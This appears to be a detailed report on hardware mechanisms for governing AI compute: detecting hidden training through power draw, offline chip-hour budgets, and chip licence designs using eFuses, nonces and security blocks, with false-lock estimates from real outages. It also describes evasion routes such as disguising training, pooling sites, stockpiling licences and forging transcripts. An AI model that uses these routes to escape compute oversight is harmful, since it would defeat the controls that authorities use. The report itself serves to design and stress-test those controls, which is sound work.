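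The figures are slightly optimistic. A snapshot from before the run passes the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there. The calculation therefore guarantees the stated chance of detection only for runs at least twice the listed size. To have the same chance of catching a run at the limit itself, the authority has to plan its inspections for runs half that size, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

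Disconnecting the chips does not help an owner against this scheme, because they take snapshots with or without a network. Finishing quickly does not help either. At full speed, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations needs about 3,900 H100s for 30 days, and about 3,700 of them would keep a snapshot. Doing the same work in four days needs about 29,000 chips, and about 9,500 of them, or a third, would keep one, so inspectors would be more likely to find a snapshot. They might find it weeks after the run has finished, so the scheme makes late disclosure likely but does not stop the run.

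It also depends on several demanding assumptions. The authority has to know who owns every relevant chip, but Shavit acknowledges that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. The most dangerous models must continue to need large training runs on data-centre chips. Owners with physical access may be able to break the firmware's protection, so inspectors must be able to see the damage if they do.

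The transcripts are perhaps the weakest part. Researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier method for proving who trained a model, and Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, because the owner knows the true transcript and might use more computing on a forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggests that owners commit to their data and settings before training begins, when they can't yet know which weights the chip will record. This safeguard doesn't easily extend to methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model generates some of its training data during training.

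The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work. Shavit had no reliable way for firmware to recognise training, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until someone found one. Until then, the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner agreed to have monitored.

### What researchers have added since 2023

The full scheme still seems far from use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes proof-of-training methods as plausible but without a working prototype. Scher and Thiergart also object that re-running parts of a rival's training requires computers that both countries trust, which they call "a tall order".

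Researchers have made more progress on recognising training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperate, but that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) studies operators who hide training, and claims the best results so far for robust monitoring.

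Power meters are especially relevant to offline periods because a data centre still draws electricity when its chips have no contact with the authority. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the regular rhythm in power use that training produces as many chips repeat the same steps together. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tested eight evasion strategies. Only one worked, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day.

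In small-scale experiments, evasion also increased the computing needed to reach the same training result by 93% to 267%. If this held for large models, work that normally takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations would occupy 100,000 H100s for roughly 6 to 11 days instead of 3, and might no longer fit into a four-day offline period. But these results come from simulated power data and small models, and the authority would need an on-site meter that the owner can't manipulate.

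Estimating the amount of hidden work from electricity use is much harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the power draw of Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity. If the authority could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the amount of hidden work that could not be ruled out fell to about 6% of capacity in the most restricted case. Power readings could therefore support a chip's own meter but would be a poor replacement for it.

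*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the electric current into a chip with what its declared work should draw. The score was nearly the same for hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI, so an alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. That would be enough to start an inquiry into a gap in the log, but it would not prove that the owner had trained a model.

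### Why a limit per chip is not enough

An owner with enough chips can do a large amount of computing offline even if each chip's time offline is strictly limited. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes H100s about 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. With a limit of four days per chip, 73,000 chips could complete it in a single offline period, and a million chips would need seven hours. A fixed limit per chip that is short enough to be safe for the largest fleets would therefore be inconvenient for small owners.

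The authority could instead limit each owner's total offline chip-hours. If it set the limit at 3.5 million, half of what the run requires, an owner of 100,000 chips could keep all of them offline for 35 hours, while an owner of 1,000 chips could do so for 146 days.

A disconnected chip cannot check how long other chips have been offline, so the authority has to apply the limit when it issues licences. It would add up the offline endurance of all the owner's chips and refuse any licence that would take the total above 3.5 million chip-hours. The total has to include chips that are online, because the owner could disconnect all of them at once.

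That sum limits a single offline period, but the owner could use the full amount again after every renewal, so the authority also needs a yearly budget. At each contact, the meters and logs show how much work the chips did offline, and the authority deducts from that budget any work the owner can't explain. If the yearly budget were also 3.5 million chip-hours, an eight-hour network failure at a site with 100,000 busy chips would use up 800,000 of them unless the logs accounted for the work. As the budget runs down, the authority could issue shorter licences or send inspectors.

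Several owners might also pool their chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so authorities may have to monitor fairly small data centres. In the long case, one such site could contribute 220,000 chip-days before its chips lock. Two sites would be enough for 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and fourteen for 10<sup>26</sup>. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists task splitting as a remaining weakness of per-chip caps on operations. For inspections, Shavit suggests treating all owners as a single owner of the world's chips. A limit on offline chip-hours could also apply to all owners combined, but governments would then have to agree on how to divide it.

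Another option is to prevent chips in different places from working together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside connections could carry a chatbot's text but would be too slow for the data that chips exchange in training. Offline hours in separate groups would be much harder to combine into one training run. But training methods are starting to need less communication between chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

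These limits apply only to chips the authority knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says the authority would very likely know of large clusters under an international agreement, but that violators might keep small secret ones. They could do forbidden research there and then use the monitored chips for the larger training runs.

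## How does a disconnected chip know that its allowance has run out?

A disconnected chip has to track its remaining allowance by itself. If its licence lasts for a set number of days, the chip needs a clock that the owner cannot change, but if the licence covers a set amount of use, a counter that nobody can turn back is enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes an authority that would issue either licences that expire after a set time or quotas of operations.

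An ordinary computer clock is unsuitable because the owner can set it to any date. Sellers of commercial software have the same problem. NVIDIA's licence servers for virtual GPU software refuse a licence if the client's clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes, to guard against clocks that someone has turned back. This check requires the two machines to be in contact, and a disconnected chip has no trusted clock to compare its own with.

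O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider a protected real-time clock, which follows calendar time even while the chip is off. It would be a counter that advances at a steady rate, corrected for temperature and pressure. A battery inside a tamper-resistant enclosure would keep it running through restarts, shipping and storage. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by only about a minute a month, so precision should not be a problem. It is harder to ensure that heat, cold or an irregular power supply cannot slow the clock. If the battery fails, the chip has to treat the date as unknown and lock until the authority supplies a new date.

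At each contact, a chip without a battery could get the date from the authority, signed together with a fresh nonce, and count forward from there. But after a power cut, it could determine only that the current date was later than the last one it had received.

### What should a licence count?

A licence could measure its allowance in calendar time, powered-on time, clock cycles, arithmetic operations or energy. These units differ mainly in how much of the allowance is used up while the chip is not working. The next table compares them for a licence that covers ten days of non-stop work, on a chip that works for eight hours a day, stands idle for eight and is off for eight. It assumes that an idle chip runs its clock at a fifth of full speed and draws a tenth of full power, and that the meter keeps its reading when the power is off.

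| The licence counts | While the chip is idle | While the chip is off | The licence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | runs down at the full rate | runs down at the full rate | 10 days |
| Powered-on time | runs down at the full rate | stays the same | 15 days |
| Clock cycles | runs down at a fifth of the rate | stays the same | 25 days |
| Energy | runs down at a tenth of the rate | stays the same | 27 days |
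| Arithmetic operations | stays the same | stays the same | 30 days |

The choice of licence matters mainly when an owner holds chips in reserve. If the owner runs a forbidden training job day and night, each of these licences lasts ten days. But under a quota of operations, a chip that has been idle for six months can still do ten days of work, so the authority knows how much computing the chip has left but not when it will stop. The earlier formula for the revocation latency, T + G in calendar days, therefore holds only if the chips are in constant use or the licence also has an expiry date.

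If the allowance is measured in calendar time, a chip three times as fast as an H100 can do three times the work on a ten-day licence, so the authority would have to shorten its licences with every new generation of chips. A quota of operations would give both chips the same amount of computing, but the authority would first have to define an operation. AI chips have separate circuits for floating-point and integer arithmetic, and the meter has to cover both because both can multiply matrices. It also needs a conversion rate between number formats, because an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

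*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests checking other readings against energy use, which it says is difficult to falsify without physical changes. An allowance measured mainly in energy would favour newer chips, because they do more work with the same amount of electricity.

Petrie chose to measure the allowance in clock cycles for the 2024 firmware design. They come closest to time in use, every AI chip can count them, and a chip probably has several clocks that it could compare to detect tampering. An owner can make a licence last longer by lowering the clock speed, but the chip then does less work per day. Finer measures were unnecessary because the design only has to switch chips on or off.

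### The firmware design of 2024

This design was meant to use hardware that chips already had. It requires three features. Secure boot lets the chip start only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection stores a minimum version number, so that nobody can reinstall older firmware that lacks the licence check. The chip also needs a small non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and cannot be rewritten by the owner. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three.

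The licence itself is a short signed file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the number of the chip it is for, and its own licence number. The chip handles it as follows:

1. When it starts up, or when its allowance reaches zero, the chip looks for an unused licence in its local storage, which can hold several.
2. It checks that the chip number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is plausible (not negative, for example), and that the signature matches the authority's public key in the firmware.
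3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, asks for new licences and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the chip first records the licence number in its protected memory and then adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

The order of the two actions in step 4 matters. If the power fails between them, the owner loses a licence. If the order were reversed, the same failure might let the owner use one licence twice.

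Petrie's sample licence of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts just under seven days and allows about 5.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations at the H100's peak speed. With one such licence each, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 40% utilisation, more than twice the EU threshold.

The protected memory in step 4 is scarce. If the chip used ordinary flash memory instead, the owner could save a copy of its contents and restore it later, so that used licences would count as unused again. Signing the record would not prevent this, because the old copy also has a valid signature. Petrie therefore suggests using spare eFuses, tiny links on the chip that an electric current can permanently break. Chips already use eFuses to store the minimum firmware version.

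Petrie describes a variant for chips with no protected memory to spare, which uses nonces instead of licence numbers. The chip needs no record of old licences, but it has to reach the authority every time it starts.

### The embedded design of 2025

In September 2025, Petrie proposed that the manufacturer spread the lock across thousands of small circuits on each chip, called security blocks, instead of relying on a single piece of firmware. Each block would control a simple but necessary function, such as some of the chip's additions or a switch that directs data. Without a valid licence, a block would stop performing its function, and the chip's results would become faulty. The lock has to withstand an attacker who can alter individual circuits but cannot alter thousands of them without damaging the chip.

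Each block contains a random number generator, a circuit that checks signatures, and its own allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, and falls by one with each operation the block permits. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

The random number generator produces a new 128-bit nonce for each licence, so the block doesn't need to store past licences. The block also doesn't store a secret, because the authority's public key is part of its wiring.

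The counter does not limit the length of a licence. If a block performs at most one operation per clock cycle, a 48-bit counter is enough for a daily licence and a 52-bit counter for a monthly one. But each block counts only its own operations, so the busiest block runs out first. An owner has to renew before that block's counter reaches zero, even if most of the other blocks have plenty left.

Short licences also mean more work for the authority, because every block needs its own licence. With daily licences and 1,000 blocks per chip, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need 100 million signed licences a day, or about 1,160 per second. Monthly licences would reduce this to about 39 per second. Petrie estimates that the nonces from one chip total about 10 kilobytes, so each renewal would involve about a gigabyte for the whole fleet. Ordinary servers can handle these quantities, so daily licences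 seem feasible as far as the authority's workload is concerned.

### How many licences can a chip record?

Petrie recommends that a chip combine blocks of different types, so that one unforeseen weakness does not unlock all of them. One variant needs no random number generator. It forms each nonce from the block's own number and a count of the licences it has used, and stores the count in antifuses, which start as open circuits and conduct permanently after a high voltage is applied.

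Each fuse or antifuse can change only once, so every new licence uses up at least one bit, and a 100-bit memory can record at most 100 licences. O'Gara and colleagues likewise consider burning fuses one by one practical only for rare events, such as activating a licence.

Another variant uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the authority a copy. The nonce determines which 50 of them a valid licence must contain. Each licence therefore reveals some of the bits, and about 100 licences can be issued before half of them are exposed. Petrie assumes monthly licences so that at least half remain unknown after five years.

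The next table spreads the licences evenly over five years and assumes that the chip never restarts.

| Memory | Licences it can support | Shortest possible licence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 spare eFuse bits (2024 design) | 50 | 37 days |
| 100 spare eFuse bits (2024 design) | 100 | 18 days |
| 500 spare eFuse bits (2024 design) | 500 | 3.7 days |
| 2,000 antifuse bits per block (2025 variant) | 2,000 | 22 hours |
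| 10,000 secret bits per block (2025 variant) | about 100 | 18 days |

Petrie guesses that existing chips have tens or hundreds of unused eFuse bits. A chip with 100 of them would use them up in less than two years on weekly licences. Petrie proposes making each licence larger, but this also lets a chip run offline for longer. An authority that relied on the firmware design might therefore have to accept licences of several weeks on some chips, even if it preferred shorter ones.

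The embedded variants have tight limits too. Daily licences over five years use about 1,826 of the 2,000 antifuse bits, which leaves enough for 35 restarts a year if each restart requires a new licence. Monthly licences over the same period use 60 of the 100 licences that the secret-bit variant supports, which leaves enough for eight restarts a year. With daily licences, that variant would reach its limit after 100 days, and each block would need about 180,000 secret bits to last five years.

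On a chip with both daily and monthly blocks, the daily ones determine when the chip locks, because the chip needs every block in order to run. The monthly blocks are a backup that would keep the chip from running for more than a month, plus any grace period, if the daily ones failed.

### Why a restart can end offline running

In both of Petrie's designs, the chip stops as soon as its allowance reaches zero. An authority that wants to grant a grace period therefore has to include it in the licence. In the long case from earlier, with a report due every 30 days and 14 days of grace, the first licence would be for 44 days. Later licences should replace only what the chip has used since the last contact, normally 30 days. If the authority issued 44 days every time, the owner would gain 14 days with each renewal, and after twelve renewals could run the chip offline for 168 days longer than intended.

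A restart erases this allowance, including the grace period. A chip with the embedded design that loses its connection right after a renewal can run for 44 days without a restart, but if it loses power on day 12, it locks that day. Its blocks start again at zero and generate new nonces, so a licence the owner has kept in reserve no longer matches. If an honest owner's site lost power and its network connection together, its chips would lock too, however long the grace period.

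Restarting is less disruptive in the firmware design. The chip loses the rest of its current licence but keeps unused ones in storage. A chip with one spare weekly licence can therefore restart once and run for another week. Without a spare, it locks immediately.

The chip could run for a short grace period after every restart, but it would have to keep a lasting record of the restarts. Otherwise someone could keep it running indefinitely by restarting it whenever the grace period was about to end.

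Saving the meter reading would avoid most of the loss. O'Gara and colleagues suggest copying it to flash memory about once an hour, with a capacitor to power a last copy when the electricity fails. Hourly copies over five years come to about 44,000 writes, whereas a copy every second would take 158 million and wear out the flash memory long before then. Without a capacitor, the chip could deduct a full hour at each restart, so that the owner gains nothing by cutting the power. The owner would then lose at most an hour of allowance per restart. But the saved reading has to be in memory that the owner cannot overwrite or restore from a copy, and Petrie's main designs try to do without such memory.

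The next nonce is predictable in the antifuse variant, so if all blocks on the chip use that variant, the authority could instead issue a licence in advance for use after a power failure. It would have to count this licence as a spare when it calculates the stopping latency.

### Preventing a stockpile

Every spare licence lets a disconnected chip run longer. For the firmware design, Petrie suggests that the authority prevent hoarding by asking for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing it more.

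The proof is an attestation, a statement signed by the chip that includes the highest licence number it has used. If an owner may hold one spare licence, and the chip's statement shows that it is using number 10, the authority can issue number 11 as the spare. It then refuses to issue number 12 until another statement shows that the chip has started number 11. An outdated statement doesn't help the owner, because the numbers only go up and an older statement would show fewer used licences. Restarts don't affect the count, because the chip records each licence as it starts it.

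Without this check, the number of spares in the earlier formula, (n + 1)T + G, would be limited only by the number of licences the authority had issued. Petrie rates attestation as only of medium importance, below firmware verification and protected memory, but it seems essential for an authority that wants to be able to stop all chips within a known time.

With a trusted clock, the chip could follow a simpler rule. Each licence could include a date after which the chip refuses to activate it, as O'Gara and colleagues propose. Unused licences would then expire even if the owner never sent a statement. But a licence activated before its date could still last a long time on an idle chip, unless the date also ended its allowance.

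The embedded design uses nonces to limit stored licence files, since a licence works only with the block and nonce the authority signed it for. But an owner could still renew early and build up a large allowance inside the blocks, so the authority has to ask for proof of use in this design too. The blocks count operations, not days, so an idle chip could keep its allowance for as long as it has power.

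### Prototypes and estimates since 2024

Both designs exist only on paper. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a first demonstration of the firmware would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that in the best case it could be deployed within a year. More than two years later, no chip maker has publicly released such firmware. Deploying it would require the chip makers' cooperation, because secure boot accepts only code they have signed.

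*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the embedded design with two alternatives. One is a separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, which checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect than thousands of blocks spread over the chip's surface, but if it fails there is no other safeguard, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The other is to adapt the performance counters that chips already have, which would be the cheapest and least secure option. The paper favours adapted counters for domestic rules in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for international agreements. The mechanisms for which it finds no working prototype include on-chip metering and hardware off-switches.

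In a Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) built the closest thing to a prototype, an off-switch added to two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. Forzani verified it at the level of circuit descriptions, without manufacturing a chip. The switch responds to a 64-byte message, which it authenticates with a stored secret key, and uses a counter to reject repeated messages. Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a millionth of a second at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The cryptographic circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

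These results support Petrie's view that the circuits for checking messages can be small. But Forzani's switch stops the chip when a command arrives, so the thesis does not test an allowance that runs down by itself.

Hardware changes would also take years to reach most data centres. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adding new security hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had begun in October 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Until then, an authority would have to rely on firmware, for which the spare fuses on existing chips limit the number of licences, or on nonces that require contact at every start.

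## How often would chips be locked although their owners broke no rule?

A false lock is a lock on a chip whose owner has broken no rule. It could happen because one chip's renewal goes wrong, a site loses its connection to the authority, or the authority's own service breaks down. These failures differ mainly in how many chips they affect, from one to every licensed chip in the world. No AI chip in service depends on such renewals, so nobody has measured how often they fail. The estimates below combine assumed failure rates with records of interrupted training runs, cloud outages and internet shutdowns.

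### One failed renewal in a large training job

In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, so a single locked chip, or even a throttled one, holds up all the others.

Suppose each renewal fails once in 100,000 tries, and the failures are independent. In a job with N chips, the chance that at least one renewal fails per round is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>N</sup>

Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 H100s. For a job of that size, the chance that at least one chip is locked although its owner broke no rule is 15% per round. For 100,000 chips, it is 63%.

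Ordinary hardware faults add up in the same way. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI accelerator). Even if each GPU's network link lasted five years on average, the first failure would probably stop the job within half an hour. Five years is about 44,000 hours, so with 100,000 links, one would fail every 26 minutes on average.

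Real training runs have been similarly fragile. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, though Meta still kept the chips productive more than 90% of the time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. With the usual eight GPUs per server, that job was interrupted about every 2.6 hours.

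For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of one failure every 18 minutes, while *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes. Scaling up the rate from the 32,000-GPU job would give one every 50 minutes, so either each server fails more often in larger clusters or the figures measure different things.

The next table compares these rates with failed renewals, at one failure in 100,000 tries and without retries.

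| Chips in the job | Chance of a failed renewal per round | Average time between failed renewals, daily licences | Average time between failed renewals, 30-day licences | Average time between other interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 15% | 6 days | 6 months | 3 hours |
| 32,000 | 27% | 3 days | 3 months | 2.6 hours |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 day | 1 month | 18 minutes |

Even daily licences would add only 1% to 4% to the interruptions these jobs already have. On the largest cluster, one in 1,250 renewals would have to fail before failed renewals caused as many interruptions as everything else combined.

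Petrie's embedded design is more demanding because every security block needs its own licence. At the same failure rate, 1,000 of the 100 million licences that 100,000 chips need per round would fail. Retries would prevent most of these failures. If a second attempt is as reliable as the first and independent of it, both fail only once in 10 billion cases, and with daily licences the cluster would have one failed block every 100 days. A third attempt would make such failures negligible. But retries cannot help if the cause persists, for example if the authority has recorded the wrong number for a chip.

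Developers can also limit how much training time a single locked chip wastes. When a GPU fails in an ordinary training job, all the others have to return to the last saved state, which takes up to 10 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues divide the job into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. If one GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others continue, which raises the share of time spent on useful work to 80%. In such a job, a false lock would idle a few thousand chips instead of 100,000 for some minutes.

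An honest owner's renewal can also fail because the authority misreads the evidence. O'Gara and colleagues list false alarms in location checks as an open problem, since network congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is. If congestion doubles the delay, it also doubles the greatest distance at which the chip could be, so the chip could appear to be in a prohibited country. Chips at one site share a network, so they would probably fail the check together, and retries would help little until the congestion cleared.

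### Outages against the time a chip has left

An outage causes a false lock only if it lasts longer than the chip can still run. Suppose that chips renew exactly when their licences run out, hold no spares, and have renewal dates spread evenly over the interval T. If all of them lose contact for a time L, then

share of chips that lock = (L − G) / T

An outage locks no chips if it is shorter than the grace period G, and locks all of them if it is longer than the licence period T plus G. With a one-hour grace period, a 14.5-hour outage would lock 56% of the chips if licences lasted a day, and about 2% if they lasted 30 days.

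Large cloud outages can last from a few hours to more than a day. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* gives lengths for those of 2026, mostly from a tracker run by the company Control Plane. The longest completed outage in the tracker's list began when lightning disturbed the cooling at a Microsoft site in the western United States, and it lasted 22 hours. Haranas's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft's email and office services failed for over 24 hours in November 2026. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a 14.5-hour failure of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in October 2025. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) records a worldwide Google Cloud failure that lasted three hours in June 2025.

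Government internet shutdowns last from hours to months. Cloudflare observed that Sudan cut mobile networks for about three hours a day during school examinations in July 2025. Iran's 2026 shutdown lasted 2,093 hours, or 87 days, according to figures from the monitoring group NetBlocks cited in Dovhaniuk's *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*.

Damage to submarine cables is also frequent. *Cloudflare reports sharp global fall in shutdowns, outages* (Williams, 2026) mentions incidents in the Caribbean, Africa and South Asia in late 2025 alone. If a country has several cables, traffic can take another route, so a cut may only slow connections. Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022, and its main island waited more than five weeks for the repair.

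The next table applies these lengths to the worst case, in which a chip's licence runs out just as the outage begins and only the grace period keeps it running.

| Outage | Length | G = 1 hour | G = 1 day | G = 3 days | G = 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, exam shutdowns, July 2025 | about 3 hours a day | locks | runs | runs | runs |
| Google Cloud, worldwide, June 2025 | 3 hours | locks | runs | runs | runs |
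| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 6 hours | locks | runs | runs | runs |
| Google Cloud, London, October 2026 | 6 hours | locks | runs | runs | runs |
| Microsoft Azure, eastern US, April 2026 | 12 hours | locks | runs | runs | runs |
| AWS, Virginia, October 2025 | 14.5 hours | locks | runs | runs | runs |
| Google Cloud, Netherlands, July 2026 | 15 hours | locks | runs | runs | runs |
| AWS, Virginia, May 2026 | 21.5 hours | locks | runs | runs | runs |
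| Microsoft Azure, western US, May 2026 | 22 hours | locks | runs | runs | runs |
| Microsoft email and office services, November 2026 | over 24 hours | locks | locks | runs | runs |
| Tonga, broken cable, 2022 | over 5 weeks | locks | locks | locks | locks |
| Iran, national shutdown, 2026 | 87 days | locks | locks | locks | locks |
| AWS, United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, from March 2026 | over 8 months | locks | locks | locks | locks |

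A one-hour grace period would be too short for every outage in the table, while three days would outlast all the cloud outages except those in the Gulf, where drone strikes damaged the buildings. Extending the period from three days to two weeks would make no difference for any outage in the table, but it would help in some other cases. Cloudflare counted more than 180 internet disruptions in 2025, including complete outages of several days, according to HSToday's *Cloudflare Reports Fewer Global Government Internet Shutdowns, Ongoing Disruptions in Late 2025* (2026).

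These are some of the worst outages of recent years. TechRadar's *Not prepared for cloud outages?*, an opinion piece by a software company's chief executive, cites 45 critical cloud interruptions that lasted just over 150 hours in total, an average of about three hours and 20 minutes each. Published lists also leave out most local faults, such as when a digger cuts the cable to a single data centre.

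Several of the outages were power or cooling failures. Chips at the affected site could not have computed anyway, so a licence would have mattered only once the site was working again. These cases are more useful for estimating how long an authority's own servers could be down.

Control Plane counted 62 major outages at four providers between January 2020 and November 2026, or a little over two per provider per year. If an authority's service failed twice a year for 15 hours each time, a chip with daily licences and a one-hour grace period would lock about 1.2 times a year. With a one-day grace period, it would not lock during these outages. The estimate is pessimistic for an authority with servers in several regions, because most of the counted outages affected only one region.

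### When the authority's service fails

Other owners can carry on if one site loses its connection, but if the authority stops issuing licences, every chip's remaining time runs down at the same time, even if its connection works. Moving work to another data centre doesn't help in that case.

The AWS outage of October 2025 shows how a fault could lock chips whose owners broke no rule. Amazon's physical servers hold short leases that resemble chip licences, and a management system checks each server every few minutes and renews its lease. Shortly before midnight on 19 October, a database the system relied on became unreachable, and leases began to expire. Servers with expired leases could not start new virtual machines, but those already running were unaffected. If the servers had contained chips that lock when a licence expires, the running virtual machines would have lost access to those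 chips.

After the database was repaired, the management system began at 2:25 in the morning to renew leases for all the affected servers. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers eventually limited incoming requests and restarted some of the management machines. By 5:28, three hours after the database was repaired, every server had a lease again.

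Some effects lasted even longer. In Amazon's data-analysis service, Redshift, credentials expired because the machines could not refresh them. Redshift automatically tried to replace the machines, but the outage also blocked the launch of replacements. Some customers could not use their systems until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began. A one-day grace period would have been long enough for the main outage but not for these later effects.

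Google's failure in June 2025 was even closer to a failed authority, because it affected the service that checks whether each request is permitted. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, describes services that worked but could not get authorisation. Google had introduced the faulty code region by region, but this did not reveal the error because the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change. When such a change arrived with blank fields, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds and the checking service crashed everywhere, according to the Google report that Willison (2025) quotes.

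An authority that wants to withdraw permission quickly needs a similar way to change policy everywhere at once, so a mistake could spread just as fast. Introducing every change in stages would reduce this risk but delay a genuine stop. The grace period in chip licences gives some protection, because a mistaken refusal locks no chip until G has passed. In the earlier short case, staff would have three days to notice and correct the mistake.

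A server that returns wrong data can do more harm than one that doesn't respond. Amazon's customer support site had a rule to bypass an account check if the check did not respond. During the October outage, the check returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate users. An authority could likewise prepare for servers that don't respond and still refuse thousands of honest owners because its database returned the wrong records.

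Attackers could also cause false locks on purpose. O'Gara and colleagues warn that someone could flood the servers used for location checks with traffic until they stop responding. Attackers could stop other people's chips this way if licence renewals depend on those checks, or they could flood the licence servers instead. Neither attack requires breaking any cryptography. The attackers would only have to block renewals for longer than the chips can run offline, which is far harder to do for three days than for an hour.

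### Restarts during an outage

The table above covers only chips that stay switched on. In Petrie's embedded design, a chip has no allowance when it powers on, so a chip that restarts during an outage locks at once and stays locked until it can reach the authority.

Restarts are common in large clusters. In the 32,000-GPU job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, 77 of 678 interruptions came from system reboots and kernel faults (errors in the core of the operating system, which engineers usually fixed by rebooting). With the same mix of causes and a failure every 18 minutes, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have such a restart about every 2.6 hours. If engineers also restarted the server after all other faults, there would be a restart every 18 minutes. An outage at the authority could therefore halt a large training job within hours, even if each chip had two weeks of grace left.

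Standby servers could take over from the locked ones, but only if they are already switched on and hold valid licences. At one restart every 18 minutes, an outage of 14.5 hours would use up 48 servers, or about 390 chips. This is less than 0.4% of the cluster, so the owner could keep enough standbys. The bigger danger is a power cut that restarts the whole site.

After a power cut, all chips request licences at once. Suppose an authority serves 100,000 chips of the embedded design, which together need 100 million licences. If the licences are monthly, it normally issues 39 per second. With twice that capacity, it would need 15 days to issue all the licences after a full restart. With daily licences, and again twice the normal capacity, it would need 12 hours. The authority therefore needs enough capacity for mass restarts, especially if long licences keep its routine workload small.

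### Renewing before the licence runs out

Owners can avoid many false locks by renewing early. If a full allowance lasts ten days, an owner who renews it every day always has at least nine days left when an outage begins, while one who waits until it runs out may have none. With daily renewal, no outage in the table that lasted less than a week would have locked the chips, even without a grace period, provided the chips did not restart.

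Early renewal does not delay the stop as long as the authority caps the total at ten days and replaces only what the chip has used. A chip that goes silent still locks after ten days at the latest, and the missing report now shows up after one day. In general, without spare licences:

stopping latency = time always in hand + time between renewals

The longest outage a chip can always survive equals the allowance and grace it has left just before a renewal. If owners need this to be one day, the stopping latency is two days with daily renewals and 25 hours with hourly renewals. It cannot fall below one day, because a chip that can run through a one-day outage for an honest owner will also run that long for a violator.

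The drawback is that chips must make contact more often. Topping up daily instead of every ten days takes ten times as many licences, or about 1,160 per second instead of 116 for the same 100,000 chips. Servers can handle this, but not all chips can. A chip that uses up one of its 100 spare fuse bits for each licence would run out in 100 days.

Petrie advises that licences last long enough, "e.g., days", to restore contact. The outage records support this advice at least for cloud failures, nearly all of which ended within about a day. But Petrie's design also allows daily licences, and a chip that renews one at the last moment has no time left to restore contact if an outage blocks the renewal. The authority would have to combine daily renewals with an allowance or a grace period of several days.

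### Retries and expiry dates

When many machines retry at once, they can overload a service that has just recovered. In Google's June 2025 failure, restarting tasks overwhelmed the database they depended on, and the largest affected region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, according to Google's account, as reproduced by Ventrata. Google's checking service lacked the usual safeguard, randomised exponential backoff. With this safeguard, each machine waits a random time before retrying, and the average wait grows after every failure.

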